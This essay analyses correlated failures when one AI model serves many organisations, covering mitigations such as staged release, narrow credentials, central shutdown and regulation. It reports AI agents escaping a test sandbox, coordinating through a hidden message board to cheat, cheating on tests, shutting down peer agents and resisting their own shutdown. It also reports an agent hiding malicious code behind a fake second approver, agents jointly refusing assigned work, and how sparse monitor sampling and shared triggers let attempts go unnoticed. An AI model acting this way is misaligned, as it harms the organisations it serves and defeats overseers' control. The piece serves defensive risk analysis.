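Copies of a language model are much better than people at making the same choice without communicating. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a color or a positive number. In one condition, players only had to give a valid answer. In another, they would win only if their answer matched another player's, and in a third, only if it differed. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times per condition, with no shared memory between the answers.

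Their measure is the agreement rate, the chance that two players give the same answer. If a model gives answer i with probability pᵢ, two independent copies agree with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The table shows the average agreement rates for two people and for two copies of the same model.

| Players | Any valid answer | Matching wins | Differing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
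| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models departed from their usual answers when they had to match another player. They chose the number 1 only 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match, presumably because it is the easiest number to agree on. Models from different companies matched each other less often than copies of the same model did. Even so, pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time without any reward for matching, more than twice the human rate.

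Whether copies of a model could coordinate by independently picking the same day to act depends on how many of them have to match. Suppose each copy picks the most popular day 85% of the time, and the remaining picks are spread over many other days. Two copies would then match about 72% of the time (0.85²), but ten copies would all match only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). A plan that fails if any one of the ten picks the wrong day would therefore usually fail. A plan that needs only a majority of 10,000 copies would nearly always have enough, because about 8,500 would pick the same day.

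Copies of a model are worse than people at choosing different answers from each other, which a plan with several roles requires. Google's Gemma 3 matched its copy 93% of the time even when the copies could win only by giving different answers, although DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 11%. The copies in the experiment had identical instructions and nothing to tell them apart. The hospital's agent and the bank's agent have different instructions and jobs, which would help them take different roles but make it harder for them to settle on the same action. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models different personas, agreement fell in all three conditions.

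The models also made little use of the fact that they were playing against themselves. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy, or that it was a person, changed the model's written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

The experiment measures an ability but doesn't test whether the models would use it for harm, because the researchers told them they were in a matching game and naming a city hurts nobody. The researchers tested these models in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

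### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Agents have also coordinated through messages, most clearly in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* notes that the OpenAI models responsible had first escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw.

OpenAI's researchers gave more detail on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Anderson, the agents had set up a hidden message board in an internal system they had compromised. They shared attack methods there and began to call themselves a "swarm". Some used methods others had posted, which may have let them succeed where they would have failed alone. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because its peers were doing so.

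The agents only ever wanted the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them, so that they could cheat. They seem to have looked for other agents mainly after getting stuck. Their behavior resembles Christiano's cascade in one respect, because an agent treated the others' participation as a reason to take part. But nothing suggests that they had been waiting for a chance to seize control.

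It is hard to tell how much the messages changed the agents' behavior. An agent probably would not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read it may have needed little persuading. This could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. OpenAI believes it contributed to the problem by training agents to work under another agent's direction, which may have made them too ready to defer to one another.

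The conditions were also unusually favorable to the agents. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. All the agents belonged to one company, worked on related tests and could reach the same internal system, whereas the hospital's agent and the bank's agent have different tasks and run on separate networks.

### Mythos 5 in the UK tests

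Agents in separate test runs can also find one another on the public internet. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28, 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

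In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. It used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. This was one agent posing as two people, so it doesn't by itself show coordination between agents. But according to Anderson, the institute also reported that Mythos 5 agents in different runs had coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents created.

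For unrelated organizations, this is more worrying than the Hugging Face case, because agents at the hospital, the bank and the software firm might all be able to reach the same public website even though the three share no internal system. Still, the agents in the UK tests were all attempting the same challenge, so they had reason to look in the same places and could use what the others had left there. Anthropic notes that the institute was also running Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards.

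Such tests do not necessarily lead to coordination. Each of the separate security incidents that Anthropic investigated involved a single Claude instance, and none of the instances tried to coordinate with other agents.

### When copies compete

Copies of the same model can also compete with each other. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave several Mythos 5 agents math problems and accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited allowance of model calls. The agents shut down others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves.

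Anderson describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude agents working on the same code had instructions to convert it to different programming languages. They often tried to stop one another, and some used malicious software for sabotage.

Both experiments suggest that agents can share a disposition without sharing a goal. If every copy is strongly disposed to finish its own task, the hospital's agent will try to get an invoice paid while the bank's agent tries to get a patch installed. Helping each other would do little for either task, and a payment dispute between the hospital and the bank could lead the agents to work against each other.

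### Two routes for misbehavior to spread

Anderson describes two ways many agents could suddenly start misbehaving, even if none had a harmful aim beforehand. Misbehavior can spread from agent to agent through messages, or many agents can pick it up from something in their shared environment.

A case in Anthropic's August report shows how an attitude can spread through messages. Researchers had several agents look for training data that could make a model misaligned and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in their shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then refused to continue as well. A human found out after three days, and only because the work was going slowly. Many people would sympathize with the agents' reason, but harmful ideas might spread in the same way. Anthropic called the episode concerning.

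Whether such an idea keeps spreading depends on how many agents each affected agent influences. Suppose an affected agent leaves a message that k others read, and each reader adopts the idea with probability q. The average number of new cases from each old one is

R = k × q

If ten agents read each message and 5% of them adopt the idea, R is 0.5. Each original case then produces an average of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 cases, including itself, before the spread stops. If R is above 1, the idea can keep spreading until no new readers remain. The number of readers per message, k, could be large inside one company's research cluster. It is probably small for the hospital's purchasing agent, which mostly exchanges email with suppliers.

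Spread from a shared environment doesn't depend on R. If 10,000 agents read the same popular web page and something on it changes the behavior of 5% of them, 500 agents are affected without communicating with each other. Anderson's examples of shared environments are a very common website and the single large codebase that all of an AI company's agents work on. The trigger could be a backdoor phrase, a persuasive idea or a subtle association that a human reader would not notice.

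A shared environment is the more plausible route to coordination among agents in unrelated organizations. These agents already read the same software documentation, and agents running on several companies' models installed researchers' test packages that such documentation pointed to. Similar installations across many organizations would be a correlated failure, and would become coordination only if the affected agents then began to adjust to one another.

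Anderson concludes from the Hugging Face case that when one instance becomes misaligned in a particular context, others are likely to follow. That may be true of agents working on the same test and sharing a message board, but the case provides little evidence about agents with different jobs. Other research on spread between agents is mixed. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the risk currently easy to reduce, and one by Weckbecker and colleagues on subtle associations, which would be much harder to filter out.

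### Would anyone notice in time?

A complex plan is harder to spread unnoticed than a simple tendency. Instances normally share no memory, so a detailed plan has to exist somewhere as text, where a monitor may find it. Longer plans and plans that need more agents produce more of this text. In its April assessment, Anthropic lists "constraints on the propagation of complex plans and of context-dependent misalignment" among its safeguards.

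This safeguard works only if someone reads the text and understands it. OpenAI cleared the Hugging Face attackers' first message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set up another. Agents at unrelated organizations might leave the text on a public site that none of those organizations monitors. A failure caused by a shared trigger needs no plan, so there would be no messages to intercept.

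Anthropic also relies on its argument that a model attempting harm will probably do so more than once. With many independent opportunities, the chance of exactly one attempt peaks at about 37%, when the expected number of attempts is one. The table compares that case with one where attempts are rarer and one where they are more frequent.

| Expected attempts | None | Exactly one | Two or more | Chance that an attempt is the only one, if any occurs |
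|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 96.0% | 3% |

Anthropic's argument is strong for a model that would attempt harm often. If five attempts are expected, exactly one is very unlikely. But the 37% limit is less reassuring than it looks for a rare tendency. If only 0.1 attempts are expected, there probably won't be any, but if one does occur, it is 95% likely to be the only one, so monitors would have just one chance to catch it.

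The argument also depends on monitors checking enough of what the model does. The security blogger reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checked 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. If actions are sampled at random, a monitor with a 25% rate has a better than even chance of checking at least one of three attempts. At 0.2%, the model would have to make about 350 attempts for the same chance. According to the blogger, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

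In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts the argument for a different reason. He argues that the early attempts might look like the minor misbehavior Anthropic already sees and tolerates, so nobody would treat them as a warning. He also points out that Anthropic noticed three of its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review old tests.

### When one trigger sets off every copy

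The 37% limit assumes that the attempts are independent, so the argument fails if one event sets off every copy. Suppose 10,000 copies will each attempt something harmful at a random time during the year. The first attempt will probably come within hours. If the provider recognizes it and stops the model a day later, about 27 more copies (10,000 / 365) will have acted. Now suppose all 10,000 respond to the same date or the same widely read text. The model still makes more than one attempt, as Anthropic predicts, but the attempts happen at about the same time, so the provider can't use one to prevent the rest.

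A failure set off by a shared trigger would be easy to notice, as NotPetya was, so such a trigger is better suited to quick destruction than to espionage or a long plan.

Anthropic expects dangerous conduct to coincide only rarely with a good opportunity for it. In its April assessment, it sees no reason to think that context-dependent misalignment would be strategic or consistent across contexts, at least at current levels of ability. That view is reasonable if the triggers are arbitrary, but thezvi observes that the trigger could be the opportunity itself, such as having the leverage to gain a lot. Christiano described a model that misbehaves only when it expects to succeed, and the trigger for such a model could appear in many deployments at once.

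Anthropic mostly assessed the risk that an AI model would use its access "within an organization" to tamper with that organization's systems or decisions. The April assessment left out harm from external use because Mythos Preview was available only to a small group of customers. The August report considers eight ways to cause catastrophe. Two concern other AI developers and major governments, but none involves one model acting across thousands of ordinary organizations.

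The August report does consider external use more generally. Anthropic rates it as less risky than internal use, but calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" for harm that begins with customers, compared with "likely" for most reversible threats from its own use of the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so their review is not a separate check on how well anyone would notice many customers' agents acting together.

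## What can providers, customers and regulators do to limit a shared failure?

Providers can limit how many organizations receive a faulty model, but only the organizations can limit what their agents are allowed to do. Regulators could find out how many organizations have given one model privileged access, a number that neither providers nor customers can determine alone. Most of the available measures were developed for ordinary software, and there is little evidence of how well they work for AI agents.

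### Staged release

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small group of customers, waits, and moves on to a larger group only if nothing has gone wrong. This limits the damage from altered weights and from a harmful disposition in a new version. It doesn't help against an attack on a flaw that customers' models already have, or against a backdoor that activates on a date after the release is complete.

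Two faults at OpenAI suggest that a faulty change does much less damage when it reaches fewer systems. On December 11, 2024, OpenAI rolled out new monitoring software across all its server clusters. Every OpenAI service slowed down or failed, and full recovery took more than four hours. On July 9, 2025, a faulty change went to only one cluster, which mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* reports that this disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search feature for about 35. The two faults were different, so reach may explain only part of the difference in damage.

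The pause between groups has to be longer than people take to notice a fault. Suppose a provider releases a version to 100 customers, extends it to 1,000 after two days and to all 10,000 after four. A fault that people notice within two days reaches 100 customers. If they take three days, it reaches 1,000, and if they take five, it reaches everyone.

Faults with rare triggers can easily pass through the early stages. If one deployment in 1,000 meets the trigger during the first pause, the chance that the first 100 customers include at least one such deployment is

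1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the first group contains only software firms, the provider is also unlikely to find a fault that appears only when an agent reads hospital invoices. The provider should therefore choose early customers that do different kinds of work, though customers with the most sensitive systems have good reason to refuse.

### When the new version is an urgent repair

Staged release slows the spread of fixes as well as faults. If the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, 900 customers wait two days for it and 9,000 wait four, a total of 37,800 customer-days without protection. If attackers harm 0.1% of unprotected customers a day, the delay harms about 38 customers.

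Releasing the repair to everyone at once avoids this, but if the repair is itself faulty, it harms 9,900 more customers than a staged release that stops after the first group. If both kinds of harm are equally bad, immediate release is better only when the chance of a faulty repair is below

38 / 9,900 ≈ 0.4%

If attackers harm 1% of unprotected customers a day, the threshold rises to about 4%. Providers therefore need a faster schedule for emergencies, and the right speed depends on what they are changing. Returning to last week's version is fairly safe because customers have already used it. A stricter filter is too, because it usually fails by blocking legitimate work. New weights can change behavior in ways nobody has seen, so the pause matters most for them.

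A fast channel for emergency updates can also let harmful ones skip the delay meant to guard against them. A faulty CrowdStrike rule file bypassed the delay that customers had chosen for program updates. An attacker inside a provider would want to label an altered model as urgent so that it also avoided the delay.

### Version pinning and notice of changes

A customer that pins a version names one version in its requests instead of accepting whichever is newest. It can then test a new version before switching, and different customers switch on different days. Pinning helps most against a compromise at the source. When attackers published altered versions of the LiteLLM library, pinning protected organizations that had already pinned their version.

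Even when the weights are pinned, the provider can change its filters and serving software. The serving software caused Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025. Notices of changes are therefore more useful if they cover everything that could affect the answers, not just new model versions.

The drawback is that customers who stay on an old version keep its flaws for longer. Retiring that version can also undo the benefit, because if 4,000 customers stay on it until its last day, they all switch at the same time. A provider could avoid this by giving groups of customers different retirement dates, but it would have to keep running the old version in the meantime.

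### Signed weights and build records

A provider could sign a model's weights after training and have its servers check the signature before loading them. This would detect changes to the stored file by an intruder without the signing key, but not the effects of poisoned training data or a harmful disposition, because these would already be in the model when the provider signed it.

A build record, which lists the code, data and machines that produced a file, makes it easier to find tampering that happens before the file is signed, as it did at SolarWinds. With ordinary software, a separate team can also rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the results. This check is impractical for a leading model because retraining it would be extremely expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations would probably produce different weights.

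API customers also need evidence that the provider's server is running the signed model. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they have loaded, which would let a customer check this without seeing the weights. No publicly known attack has tested these protections at a leading provider.

### Comparing behavior across customers

Agents at 10,000 organizations might make five attempts in total to change their own permissions on a normal day. If a new version raises this to 50, the provider can see a tenfold increase, while each affected customer may see only one odd event. The provider can use this comparison to detect any of the three common causes if the harmful action leaves a recognizable pattern in the requests. A thief who uses stolen tokens without going through the model would not show up in it.

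The main drawback of monitoring by providers is the loss of privacy. A provider can reduce it by counting types of tool calls instead of reading conversations, but counts would miss a harmful payment that looks like an ordinary one. They may also leave out customers who reach the model through another company's cloud. Providers' record of tracing faults is mixed so far, since Anthropic took weeks to trace the 2025 faults in how it served its models.

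### Central shutdown

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job asks for output, the serving software finds that the job no longer has permission to run and refuses the request. The delay comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

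Control Room covers OpenAI's own research, including training, evaluation and data processing, and can't shut down the agents that customers run. OpenAI says its public service has a more centralized design, with separate procedures for withdrawing models and handling emergencies, but 凤凰网 gives no time limit for these procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, likewise treats research, internal use and release to customers as separate stages, each with its own safeguards.

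Stopping a model also doesn't revoke any customer's credentials. If OpenAI stopped the model behind the bank's patching agent, the scaffold would get no more decisions, but the agent's token would still work for anyone who had copied it.

| Problem | Provider stops the model | Customer revokes the agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| The model misuses its access | Stops it at every customer | Stops it at that customer |
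| A thief uses a copied token | No effect | Stops the thief's use of that token |
| An intruder has created a separate account | No effect | No effect |
| Other customers need the model | They lose it too | They keep it |

The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor triggers the shutdown. If the problem takes a day to notice, the shutdown adds only 0.04% to that time, so better detection would usually prevent more harm than a faster shutdown.

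Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself fails. That is sensible for research, where delays mostly hurt OpenAI itself. In a service for customers, the same design could let one fault in the safety system stop the agents at every hospital and bank it serves.

### When shutdown is the shared failure

A central shutdown can cut off every customer at once, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and three days later it received a US export control order to cut off all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't tell who was a foreign national, so it had to disable both models for all customers. This was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable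 5 and Mythos 5*).

General access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in describing the problem as minor, although it reports that CAISI's researchers also consider the safeguards extremely strong. Neither account describes any harm by customers' agents, so the episode is better evidence of a shutdown's drawbacks than of its benefits.

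Suppose a shutdown stops agents at 10,000 organizations for 19 days, or 190,000 customer-days, and prevents serious failures at 100 of them. It is worthwhile only if the average failure would do more damage than

190,000 / 100 = 1,900 days of outage at one customer

An intruder in the bank's systems might do that much damage, but a wrongly approved invoice at the hospital would not. If the provider can repair the model in one day, the threshold falls to 100 days. If 90% of customers also have a working fallback, it falls to 10 days. A customer's fallback therefore benefits others too, because it makes the provider more willing to stop a dangerous model early.

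Providers can also shut down only part of their service. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so customers could move to Opus 4.8. If a fault involves harmful actions, a provider could refuse only requests that give the model tools that can make changes. The hospital's agent could then still look up contracts but not approve payments. This would fail if a tool could make changes that its description didn't mention.

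Anthropic eventually repaired Fable 5 with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often, which is a small, ongoing inconvenience for every customer.

Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The four criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The scale would help a government decide when to intervene, but the draft criteria don't include how many organizations have given the model privileged access.

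### Credentials and approvals

Stix and colleagues advise organizations to consider every action a tool makes possible before giving the tool to an agent. They also warn that a very capable future system might persuade poorly informed users to grant it more permissions. Whoever approves new permissions should therefore not rely only on the agent's explanation of why it needs them.

A narrow credential limits the damage from all three common causes. The hospital could issue one that is valid only for paying a single invoice to a single supplier, so a mistaken or hijacked agent could not use it to pay anyone else. Narrow credentials require more administration, and agents stop when a task unexpectedly needs access that the credential doesn't cover.

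Short-lived credentials mainly help against theft. A 90-day token stolen at a random moment has 45 days left on average, whereas a one-hour token has 30 minutes. The Drift thieves exported data for about ten days. One-hour tokens would have shortened that considerably, unless the thieves had also stolen a way to get new ones. Short lifetimes do little against a misaligned model, because the scaffold keeps renewing the credential while the agent works.

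OpenAI gives its own long-running agents separate identities, along with restricted environments, automatic review and activity records. An identity for each agent lets an organization revoke one agent's access without locking out the employee who started it, and makes the logs clearer about who did what.

Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions makes careful review more practical. If the bank's agent proposes 200 actions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing all of them would take almost seven hours. If six are irreversible, reviewing those takes 12 minutes. Organizations can also make some actions reversible. If a bank holds large payments for a day, its staff have time to cancel them, and the provider has time to discover that agents elsewhere are making the same error.

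Approvals at different organizations are not fully independent, because the same model may give every reviewer the same convincing explanation. A reviewer who checks the invoice or patch itself is a better safeguard than one who reads only the agent's summary.

### Revocation and fallback

An organization should be able to revoke its agents' credentials when the AI provider is offline, compromised or slow to respond. That requires a current list of the credentials and a way to disable them in the organization's own login system. A revocation drill would help the organization find gaps, such as keys that still work after someone deletes them, as happened with OpenCode's Console.

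Revoking an agent's access can leave work unfinished. If the bank cuts off its patching agent halfway through an update, some laptops may have the new software and others the old. Staff then need instructions for finishing or reversing the job by hand.

A fallback can be an older version, another vendor's model or a manual procedure. An untested fallback may fail under the load of a real emergency. During an April 10 outage, OpenAI moved traffic from a failing server cluster to a healthy one and enlarged the healthy cluster, which caused it to fail too. A useful test therefore moves a normal day's work to the fallback, not just a few sample requests.

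If the fallback is a second vendor's model, the bank can keep the backup agent's credentials disabled until it needs them, so that they don't give attackers another way in. Switching then takes longer, and the bank has to make sure someone can enable the credentials during the emergency.

### Rules on concentration and AI

Existing rules cover different parts of the problem, and most don't require anyone to count how many organizations give privileged access to agents running on the same model.

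| Rules or work | Does it cover AI model providers? | Does it deal with access or only outages? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Directly, only if regulators designate them | Both, but supplier selection focuses on disruption |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Only if the Treasury designates them | Mainly disruption, but also the security of clients' data |
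| Bank of England and Financial Stability Board warnings | They discuss them but impose no duties | Mainly outages and correlated trading |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | Model risks and security, not each customer's credentials |
| US work on agent identity | It imposes no duties | Access |

DORA, an EU law, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their dependence on technology. They must limit access to what people and systems need, and have plans for leaving suppliers that support critical functions. Its access rules therefore cover the bank's patching agent, but the law does not apply to the hospital or the software firm.

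DORA also gives EU regulators direct oversight of critical technology suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says the regulators chose the first ones by collecting the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessing which suppliers mattered most. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says they considered how hard a supplier would be to replace and how concentrated its customers were.

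The first list, from November 2025, has 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) sorts them into large cloud companies, data centers, network companies and suppliers of financial technology. The list includes Amazon's cloud division, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has a supplier under direct oversight, while a bank that buys the same model from Anthropic does not. Oversight of Amazon's cloud service still does not test how Claude behaves.

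The UK's regime for critical third parties would let financial regulators set rules for important suppliers, including rules on how they manage changes and respond to incidents. Those rules could support staged release. They apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated, and as of January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, it had designated none.

The Bank of England's warnings about shared models mostly concern trading. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, by the blogger elmerdata, quotes the Bank's April 2025 warning that AI-based traders could take "increasingly correlated positions" if many use a few models or the same data. The Bank also discussed disruption at AI suppliers that financial firms could not quickly replace. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers among AI's risks.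 Neither the Bank's warning nor the Board's is mainly about privileged access, since agents that buy the same shares can cause a crash without misusing any credential.

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering the model itself. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from intruders. Models usually fall into this category because of the compute used to train them, but the Act also counts being available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of wide reach. Stix and colleagues note that the Act's Code of Practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and mitigate. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit the code and a similar California law. These duties fall on the developer, which usually can't see what a customer's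 credentials permit.

US work on agent identity addresses that gap more directly. In February 2026 NIST proposed a project on how organizations could identify AI agents and control what they may do. Common standards would make narrow credentials and quick revocation easier, but they would be voluntary. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further and proposes that governments require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That would probably reduce the harm at each organization, but still nobody would be responsible for adding up the exposure across all of them.

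Rules on hiring software have the same gap. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools, but elmerdata points out that the audit doesn't cover how many employers use a tool. A study of one vendor found that 42 of the vendor's models screened applicants for more than one company. The study recommends that agencies monitor monoculture as a separate risk.

Regulators could start with DORA's registers, adding the model family or version behind each service and whether an AI agent can change accounts, payments or production systems. They could then roughly count the financial firms that give each model this access, though versions change often and some software suppliers don't disclose which model they use. An attacker who obtained the combined register could see which model to target, so regulators would have to protect it.
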